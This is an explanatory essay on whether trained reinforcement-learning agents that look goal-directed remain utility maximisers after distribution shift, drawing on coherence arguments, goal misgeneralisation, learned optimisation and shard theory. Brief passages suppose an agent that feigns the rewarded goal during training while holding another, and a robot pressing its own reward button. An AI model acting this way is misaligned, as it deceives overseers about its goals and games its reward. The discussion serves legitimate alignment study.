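# Whether trained agents that look goal-directed remain utility maximisers when the distribution shifts

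## What it would mean for a trained agent to maximise a utility function

Reinforcement learning builds software agents by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and receives a number that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. After enough training, many agents look as though they have a goal, because they steer round obstacles, recover from mistakes and keep ending up in the same kind of place. Decision theory's standard model of an agent with a goal is a maximiser of expected utility. It is an open question whether this model still fits a trained program in situations unlike those in its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how such agents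 will behave in new environments.

### Policies, rewards and utilities

Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the rule. The training algorithm adjusts the weights using the *reward*, a number assigned to each step the agent takes. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, an agent gains 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step, which favours short routes.

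A *utility function* also assigns numbers, but it assigns them to outcomes, and an observer attributes it to an agent in order to explain or predict the agent's choices. An *expected-utility maximiser* always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. For an act $A$, that quantity is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, with utility 5. Leaving it at home has two possible outcomes: a soaking, with utility 0, or a dry walk with free hands, with utility 10. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser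 carries the umbrella.

If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes the free dry walk best and the soaking least. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker now leaves it behind. The choice therefore depends on the differences in utility between outcomes as well as their ranking. An experimenter who offers an agent only guaranteed outcomes learns the order of its preferences but nothing about the size of those differences.

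A *distribution shift* is a change between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later, which are called "out of distribution". Some shifts are slight, like a new maze from the same generator. The shifts that matter here separate things that always occurred together in training.

### A mouse, a piece of cheese and a lamp

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated mouse to explain what it is to have a goal. In a variant of that example, the mouse starts each trial in the middle of a room, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. A lamp also shines on one side, which during training is always the side with the cheese. Some rooms have white walls and others grey. The mouse earns a reward when it reaches the cheese, which it does every time by the end of training.

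At least three policies would produce this record. The mouse may seek cheese, seek light, or head for the cheese in rooms with white walls and the lamp in rooms with grey walls. All three policies earn full reward on every training trial, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish them by reward.

If the designer wanted a cheese-seeker, then light is a *proxy goal*, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that must hold for an agent to competently pursue a proxy after a shift. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that survive the shift, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it after the shift. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they do not determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on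 the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some rules sooner than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. A lamp visible from anywhere in the room could well be easier for a network to detect than a small wedge of cheese.

### Why the reward is not automatically the goal

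Training maximised reward, but it does not follow that reward is the mouse's goal. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes what something is *optimised* for from what it is *optimising* for. A bottle cap can be highly optimised for sealing bottles, but it pursues nothing. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans do pursue things, such as families and legacies, but few pursue replication as such. Mikulik notes that if they did, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

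The mechanics of training support the same conclusion. When the mouse picks a direction, the network computes its output from what the mouse observes, and the reward plays no part in that computation. The algorithm uses the reward only afterwards, to adjust the weights. If an experimenter froze the weights and stopped giving rewards, the mouse would go on running to the same side. So the training procedure does not automatically put the reward inside the policy. Mikulik goes further and concludes that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That conclusion is too strong, since people pursue plenty of things they cannot observe directly, and a network could in principle come to represent how its trainers score it and act on that.

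Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, takes the argument further. He argues that reward is a reinforcer, which strengthens whatever computations led to it, and should not be read as a statement of what is good. One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees that it does, but says it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In the mouse's rooms, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching cheese and for reaching the lit side.

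Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. He also allows that capable agents may come to care about reward in some weaker, secondary way. Theorems about other algorithms seem to count against him. Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states until the values stop changing. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward in every state, so a mouse trained this way would find the cheese wherever the lamp stood. However, the guarantee depends on covering every state, including those where cheese and lamp are apart, and Turner replies that no agent in the real world trains like that. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that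 reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Three readings of "is a utility maximiser"

The claim that the mouse maximises a utility function can be read *descriptively*, to mean that its behaviour so far maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that this is nearly empty, since a function can always rate whatever the agent did above everything else it might have done. The descriptive reading has content only if the function must be *simple*, meaning that it can be stated briefly in terms of a few features of outcomes.

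On a *predictive* reading, a function that fits the mouse's past behaviour must also predict what the mouse does in new situations. Under MacDermott and colleagues' similar definition of goal-directedness, behaviour is directed at a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts the behaviour well. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals and other mental states to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. Langosco and colleagues make a related distinction between "agents", whose behaviour is better explained by supposing an objective, and "devices", whose behaviour is better explained by supposing a fixed rule with no objective.

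On a *mechanistic* reading, the claim is that the network itself represents possible outcomes, attaches something like a value to each, and chooses by comparing them. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether to read claims about human utilities this way. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better when the aim is to describe how agents actually choose. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, combine elements of both interpretations. They look for goal-directedness in a policy's internals while relying on Dennett's view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed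 agent.

The same mouse can count as a utility maximiser on the predictive reading but not on the mechanistic one. Its network might contain only the rule "turn towards the brighter side". In an open room, the hypothesis that the mouse seeks light would predict every move, even though nothing in the network represents an outcome. If a pane of glass stood between the mouse and the lamp, and the way round began on the dark side, this mouse would press against the glass, whereas a mouse that compared outcomes would turn away from the light to reach it. Predictive success in a narrow range of tests is therefore weak evidence about mechanism, but it becomes stronger as the tests grow more varied.

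Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their main worry is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not still come if it could only eat the cheese later. They also point out that in a room with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious objection to asking whether the mouse really wants cheese, but a weaker one to comparing two candidate goals. In a room where cheese and a lamp are on opposite sides, "seeks cheese" and "seeks light" predict different moves, and one of them predicts better. The experimenter does need to state the candidate goals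 beforehand. Otherwise, if a mouse trained on cheddar ignores brie, the experimenter can redescribe the goal and say that it was seeking cheddar all along.

### What can happen after a shift

Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to leave mazes by a door that is always red, and is then placed in mazes with blue doors and stray red objects. It might still find the exits, twitch and walk into walls, or skilfully collect the red objects. We should add a fourth outcome, in which the agent's goal changes with the context. The table applies all four outcomes to the mouse, with the cheese on one side and the lamp on the other.

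| Outcome | What the mouse does | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal kept | Goes to the cheese in white and grey rooms | "Seeks cheese" | "Seeks light"; different cues in different rooms |
| Another goal pursued competently (*goal misgeneralisation*) | Goes to the lamp in white and grey rooms | "Seeks light" | "Seeks cheese"; different cues in different rooms |
| Goal varies with context | Goes to the cheese in white rooms, to the lamp in grey | Different cues in different rooms | Any simple utility function that ignores wall colour |
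| Competence lost (*capability failure*) | Stalls, circles, or picks sides without a pattern | No stable goal outside training | Every hypothesis that names a destination |

Goal misgeneralisation is a problem for a designer who wanted the mouse to seek cheese, but it is not evidence against utility maximisation, because the mouse may have been maximising a function of light from the start. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

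When an agent's behaviour varies with context, it is harder to tell whether the agent is maximising a simple utility function. Some variation is consistent with maximising one. For example, a mouse that goes for cheese when hungry and for a warm lamp when fed can be described by a short utility function that mentions hunger. Variation favours separate heuristics, learned rules that link features of a situation to an action without working out its consequences, when the behaviour depends on something that doesn't affect the outcomes, as wall colour presumably doesn't. Wall colour can always be added to the utility function, but after a few such additions the function is no longer simple.

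Lost competence is also ambiguous, at least on the mechanistic reading. A mouse that no longer recognises cheese under a blue lamp will perform badly even if its network still ranks outcomes as before. Agents may also cope with unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young found that small maze agents trained on one object at a time chose between two unfamiliar objects in a roughly coherent way, even though their training placed no constraint on that choice.

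Researchers hold three main views on which of these outcomes to expect. The first is that capable agents are, or become, utility maximisers. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes the related expectation that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The second view, which builds on Turner's account of reward, is that trained agents are bundles of heuristics, active in different contexts, with no single goal coordinating them. The third is that when agents fail outside the training distribution, they will mostly not be pursuing any goal.

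## The view that capable agents are or become utility maximisers

Three arguments support this view. One starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause, another from the kind of policy that varied training favours, and the last from what an agent must know to keep performing well when its surroundings change.

### Money pumps and the expected-utility theorem

Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. AI Impacts uses these cyclic preferences to show how an agent can lose money and gain nothing. The agent starts with an apple and 100 pence, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a penny, then a pear for the quince and a penny, then an apple for the pear and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple and 97 pence. After 33 rounds, it has an apple and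 one penny. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

No utility function over fruit fits this agent, because it would have to satisfy

$$U(\text{quince}) > U(\text{apple}) > U(\text{pear}) > U(\text{quince})$$

and no number is greater than itself. The agent's strategy is also *dominated*, which means that some other available strategy does better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here the better strategy was to refuse every trade. Reinforcement learning often punishes this sort of waste directly. In Brown and Young's mazes, where each step costs 0.1, an agent that walks a twelve-step loop loses 1.2 and is no nearer the goal object.

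In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about consistent preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Below, $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers $X$, and $pX + (1-p)Z$ is a lottery that yields $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise.

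- *Completeness*: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$.
- *Transitivity*: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- *Independence*: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

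Transitivity rules out the fruit cycle. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs every difference in probability. Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part should not affect which option someone prefers.

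When the axioms hold, an observer can recover an agent's utilities from its choices. The observer sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then finds the lottery between them that the agent likes exactly as much as a given intermediate outcome. The utility of that outcome is the chance of the best outcome in the lottery. In the umbrella example, the first set of utilities (5 for the encumbered walk, on a scale from 0 to 10) makes the encumbered walk as good as a 50% chance of the free dry walk. The second set (4, on a scale from 2 to 8) makes it as good as a one-in-three chance. The actual chance of staying dry without the umbrella is 40%, so the first walker carries it and the second leaves it at home.

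The coherence argument combines this theorem with the money pump. Its first premise is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Its second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue them. The conclusion is that such agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers. Thornley traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Its best-known defender is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He reasons that if humans can foresee an agent's incoherent choices with little computation, a strong enough optimisation process will already have removed them.

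### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this conclusion has no more content than the descriptive reading. His objection, which Grace reconstructs in order to answer it, rests on a utility function that anyone can write down for any policy $\pi$ whatever. If $h$ is the entire history so far and $a$ is the agent's next action, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

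Any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each step that follows the policy and 0 for each step that departs from it. (If a departure could make the episode last longer and so earn extra points later, the function can give 0 at every step after the first departure.) A robot that twitches at random on the floor maximises the function that rewards exactly those twitches. So the fact that an agent maximises expected utility does not imply that it gathers resources, resists interference or behaves alike in similar situations. Those conclusions require an assumption about what the agent cares about.

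In the same way, the fruit trader is not irrational if it values the history in which it goes round in a circle. Richard Ngo describes a similar case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's utilities attach to *world-states*, which are snapshots of the world at an instant, it has spent $150 to get back to where it started, but if they attach to *world-trajectories*, which are complete histories of the world, it may simply have wanted a round trip.

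Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over world-states, and that such a requirement would exclude some ordinary human aims. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she succeeded, since the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Even the requirement would not show that the traveller is incoherent. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, which is strictly speaking a new state, and no theorem forbids an agent to care about such differences. Ngo later added that he had lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence, though not in the post's overall argument.

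The argument must therefore consider only simple utility functions. A defender can justify this restriction on the grounds that describing something as a maximiser should help predict what it does. Two computer programs could forecast the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and selects those that maximise the contrived function. The second program is much longer and forecasts no better, so nobody has reason to describe the robot as a maximiser. The description does help with a strong chess program, because asking which move would help it win is far easier than tracing its code by hand.

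This is a sensible account of when the label "utility maximiser" is useful, in line with the predictive reading, but it does not show that capable agents will fit the label. The test also depends on who is predicting, sometimes more than on the system being predicted. For example, someone with no technical training may predict a laptop best by supposing that it wants things.

### Coherence as a pressure on agents

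Grace answers Shah differently. She accepts that coherence logically excludes no sequence of behaviour, but argues that it can still make some sequences more likely than others. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its preferences and beliefs as well as its movements. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, so their car will probably drive off in the end.

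Grace's example with an artificial agent is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. An outsider could always suppose that the assistant wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if its internal workings favour a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The agent may revise its preferences, the designers or the training process may correct it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

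She also expects reform to leave most of the original preferences in place. For example, an agent that is indifferent to swapping a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of swaps. If that is right, a more coherent agent will usually look more goal-directed, because it no longer works against itself.

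Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. According to AI Impacts, an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to be worth fixing, responds to the loss by wanting to be coherent, and can alter its own preferences. The trained mouse meets none of these conditions, though its trainers could meet them on its behalf. Reports that language models' preferences become more coherent with scale would be consistent with such a pressure, but they would not show which of Grace's routes produced the coherence.

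A harder problem is explaining what an internal preference is, other than a tendency to choose. Grace concedes that this is unclear, but her argument requires an answer to this question, because if preferences are only patterns in behaviour, Shah's construction applies to them again.

Her account also allows goals that vary with context. An agent might value red balls acquired on a Tuesday at fifteen blue balls and all other red balls at ten. Grace says that this agent has no internal pressure to change, since it treats Tuesday's balls as a different good. A slightly different agent might value every red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on Wednesdays. A trader could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls on Tuesday, buy the ball back for ten on Wednesday, and gain five blue balls a week. This works only because red balls last from one day to the next. A mouse that seeks cheese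 in white rooms and light in grey ones might never meet a trader who can carry goods between the rooms, in which case it loses nothing by being inconsistent.

### What money pumps cannot establish

Even if advanced agents avoid dominated strategies, it is doubtful that they must satisfy all four axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley finds that none of the theorems usually cited supports the first premise of the coherence argument. Dominated strategies and exploitation do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

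On the money pumps themselves, Thornley mainly challenges the completeness axiom. An agent may lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*. Most people are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, so if a dollar is added to one pot, they will take that one. Someone might instead have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them without a preference. Completeness rules out such gaps. An agent that has to choose may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent, so the need to choose doesn't justify the axiom.

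Suppose the agent holds an egg, $A$, and can swap it for the album, $B$. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, $A^-$. It has a gap between $A$ and $B$ and another between $B$ and $A^-$, so it might make both swaps and end up with $A^-$ when it could have kept $A$. But its preferences don't require it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up $A$, it would then refuse $A^-$ and keep $B$. He proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump aimed at completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for the other axioms, but as Thornley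 notes, they all assume completeness.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy might choose either the album or the cheapened egg if it had made no earlier choice, but it would always keep the album if it had given up the full egg to get it. Its choice between the same two options would therefore depend on its history, and an observer could not predict it from a utility function over the options alone, even though the agent never wastes a dollar.

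It is also hard to defend continuity by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. An agent that regards some catastrophe as infinitely bad will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets the reduction in risk that it pays for, so it has no guaranteed loss, even if the payments look excessive. Adam Bales, whose paper on exploitation Riley Harris summarises, rejects each step of the reasoning, denying that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict an agent's behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

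Of these criticisms, Shah's matters most for behaviour after a distribution shift. An agent could satisfy every axiom with a utility function that depends on wall colour, so satisfying them is no reason to expect it to seek the same thing in white rooms and grey ones. Ngo adds that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he grants that a highly capable agent would probably try to, since a future self with different aims would do less to achieve its present ones. But the distribution can shift without the agent changing. The mouse can have the same weights as before when it enters its first room with cheese on one side and the lamp on the other.

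### Selection for a general procedure

The selection argument starts from training rather than rationality. In a maze game where forty features of the layout can each be present or absent, there are $2^{40}$ possible layouts, about 1.1 trillion, and no network of ordinary size could store a separate rule for each. A procedure that builds a map and searches it for a route would need far less storage and would also work in layouts the agent had never met. The more varied the training, the more it favours such procedures over stored rules.

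*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is a search of this kind through possible networks, and it may find a network that also searches. The paper gives two reasons to expect this: search can generalise better than stored responses, and it can encode a complicated policy compactly. The paper also stresses that the learned optimiser's objective may differ from the reward, so its argument supports the view that trained agents maximise something, but not necessarily what the designers intended.

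A bolder version holds that varied enough training determines the agent's goal as well. Heuristics and proxy goals work only while they correlate with what earns reward, and every imperfect proxy stops doing so in some environment. If training includes that environment, the agent will score badly there and the algorithm will correct it. Across enough environments, the only policy that needs no further correction is one that represents the rewarded goal and works out how to reach it in each environment. Any additional goal would sometimes distract the agent and reduce its reward, so training would remove that too. Writers on AI alignment call the resulting agent a *wrapper-mind*, because one fixed goal is wrapped round all its other machinery.

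Defenders of this version accept that explicitly pursuing a goal is slow, that heuristics often do just as well in familiar settings, and that a calculator needs no goal to do arithmetic. They expect real training only to approximate the ideal case, and allow that development may stop partway, as it seems to have done in humans. But they expect each increase in variety to move agents closer to that ideal.

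### From a problem-solver to one fixed goal

The case that capable agents have a general procedure for finding plans is stronger than the case that they have a fixed goal. A route planner can find a route between any two points on a map, but the user supplies the destination. A trained agent could likewise have a powerful procedure for finding plans and take its goals from the situation it is in.

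An agent trained on thousands of games may learn to win unfamiliar ones without pursuing any goal common to them all. In each new game, it explores, builds a model of the rules, picks a target and plans. Defenders of wrapper-minds argue that, because its targets reliably lead to winning, it must derive them from a general representation of winning. But it may instead have learned to recognise types of situation, so that it tries to shoot the other side when it sees two teams with guns, and aims for checkmate when it sees a board with kings. Each target would then correlate with winning without being derived from a general representation of it. Some defenders add that such an agent would merge its separate aims once it reflected on them, but that is a further claim about reflection, which selection during training does not establish.

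As in Mikulik's example of humans and replication, the difference shows in new situations. An animal whose goal was reproductive success would be very interested to learn that it could clone itself, while one that simply wanted food, safety and healthy young would carry on as before. A similar test could give the game-player what looks like a shooting game and state clearly that whoever stands still for thirty seconds wins. If it understands the rule and its goal is to win, it should stand still. If it keeps shooting even though it can report the rule correctly, the familiar look of the game is determining its goal.

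Training also has to vary the right things. A million differently shaped rooms would not separate cheese from light if the lamp always stood beside the cheese. The trainer could move the lamp in some rooms, but other things might still go with the cheese, such as its smell or the side from which the experimenter came in. The bold version of the argument assumes variety that breaks every such link. Without an independent standard for how much variety is enough, the argument is nearly circular, because a defender could explain any agent that ended up with a different goal by saying that its training had not been varied enough.

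A further difficulty is that a very capable agent might work out what its trainers reward and pursue it for the sake of some other goal. On every training task, it would behave just like an agent that valued the rewarded goal for its own sake. Defenders reply that the two agents would behave differently only in situations unlike any in training, and that more varied training leaves fewer of these. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us what the agent will do in the unfamiliar situations that remain, which are the ones we want to know about.

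Agents also influence their own training data. Suppose an agent can go left or right and has bad luck early on along the left-hand path. It comes to expect poor results there, turns right from then on, and never discovers that the left-hand path was better. Almost all its training data comes from the right-hand path, even though the environment offered both. An agent's early habits can therefore keep it from getting the experience that would correct them, which weakens the assumption that training will eventually correct every imperfect proxy. So varied training gives us good reason to expect flexible competence and some reason to expect search inside the network, but much less reason to expect a single goal that holds in every context.

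### Robustness and causal models

The argument from robustness has the firmest mathematical support. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an agent that always acts optimally, the approximation converges on the true model.

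*Regret* is the gap between the expected utility the agent achieves and the most it could have achieved. If $\sigma$ is a shift and $\pi_\sigma$ is the policy that the agent adopts in response, the requirement is that

$$\max_{\pi} EU_\sigma(\pi) - EU_\sigma(\pi_\sigma) \le \delta$$

for every shift in the set, where $\delta$ is small. A causal model here is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. One variable stands for the agent's decision and another for utility. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition by working backwards from utility. To keep utility high while things change, the agent must take account of whatever directly affects utility. It must then take account of whatever affects those variables, and so on upstream.

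An agent's choices can reveal its model, as a simple case shows. Suppose that reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, and that under a certain shift the cheese is on the left with probability $r$. The experimenter applies this shift with probability $q$ and otherwise puts the cheese on the right. The mouse knows both $q$ and $r$, and the experimenter wants to find $r$. Going left has an expected utility of $qr$, and going right has $1 - qr$. An optimal mouse changes sides when the two are equal, so $r = 1/(2q)$. If it changes sides at $q = 0.625$, the experimenter can infer that $r = 0.8$. A mouse with regret of up to 0.1 might change sides a little early or late, so the experimenter could infer only that $r$ lies between 0.72 and 0.88. With enough shifts of different kinds, an experimenter can recover causal structure as well as single probabilities.

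The original theorem excluded cases in which the agent's action affects utility through other parts of its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction, so the theorem also covers agents such as an industrial robot that moves about, uses tools and transforms products. The paper also provides an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies. Richens and colleagues (2025) also extended the original work, replacing the set of shifts with a set of goals. They showed that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to recover a predictive model of its environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and handles longer goals.

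These results concern what a robust agent must know and do not show that it will keep its goal. In their theorem, Richens and Everitt fix the utility function and assume that the agent continues to score well on it after each shift. At least on the predictive reading, they therefore assume that the goal persists. The theorem does not show that an agent trained in a narrow range of situations will meet that assumption in others. In the sequel on general agents, the goal is an input that varies from task to task, so the agent that most clearly needs a world model may have no goal of its own.

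The theorems also apply to an agent with the wrong goal. A mouse that reaches the lamp wherever the experimenter moves it, and whatever stands in the way, has low regret under a utility function based on light. It must have learned much about what determines where the light falls and how to get there. Its regret under a utility function based on cheese is high in every room where the cheese and the lamp are on opposite sides.

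## The view that trained agents are bundles of context-dependent heuristics

Some researchers expect even capable agents to be large collections of rules like the mouse's "turn towards the brighter side". Their argument starts from how a training update changes a network.

### What one reward does to a policy

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, known as REINFORCE, lets the agent act and then adjusts the network's weights:

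$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the agent's situation, $a$ for the action it took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, measures how much a small change in each weight would raise the logarithm of that probability. $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small number that scales the adjustment. A rewarded action therefore becomes more likely in that situation and in others that the network treats similarly.

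Suppose the mouse's network has only two weights, $w_c$ for cheese and $w_l$ for light, and the mouse goes left with probability

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c x_c + w_l x_l)}}$$

The input $x_c$ is 1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The lamp gives a stronger signal, so $x_l$ is 2 or −2. Both weights start at zero, so the mouse is equally likely to go left or right on its first choice. The cheese and lamp are on the left, the mouse happens to go left, and it earns a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update raises $w_c$ to 0.25 and $w_l$ to 0.5. In the same situation, the mouse will now go left 78% of the time.

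Every rewarded trial raises the two weights in the same proportion. When they reach 1 and 2, the mouse finds the cheese in 99.3% of training trials. If the experimenter puts the lamp on the opposite side from the cheese, the mouse goes to the lamp 95% of the time. More training in the old rooms would not help, because the weights would keep the same proportion and the updates shrink as the probability of the rewarded action approaches 1.

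In the formula, the reward is only a multiplier, so doubling it for a given action doubles the size of the update but doesn't change its direction. Nothing in the update gives the network a representation of reward or a tendency to seek it. The mouse develops a strong tendency to go towards light and a weaker one to go towards cheese, because both make the rewarded action more likely.

Turner originally wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The small mouse network shows why the difference matters, because its first choice was random and involved no computation about cheese or light, yet the update created both tendencies.

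These tendencies can also be specific to a context. If the network had another weight whose input was zero in white rooms, rewards earned there could not change that weight. The mouse could then learn one rule in white rooms and a different one in grey rooms. Real networks use most of their weights in many situations, so what they learn in one situation usually affects their behaviour in others. Turner suggests that this happens more easily when the situations share a concept the network already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

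### Whether reward can become the goal

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a human presses a button to reward it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that already cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

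This argument assumes that the robot came to care about rubbish before it could think about reward. Turner asks why a robot trained in a blue room should start out thinking about reward any more than about blue walls. One answer is that reward, unlike blue walls, is common to every task. Turner accepts that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training could strengthen reward-seeking across both tasks, but each task-specific habit only in its own context.

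Language models make the assumption about timing harder to defend, because they learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning alone to produce a system that mainly seeks reward.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope built *shard theory* on this account of reward, first as an explanation of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a *shard* as an influence on decisions that forms through reinforcement and becomes active in certain contexts. If someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Similar thoughts then come more easily around that friend.

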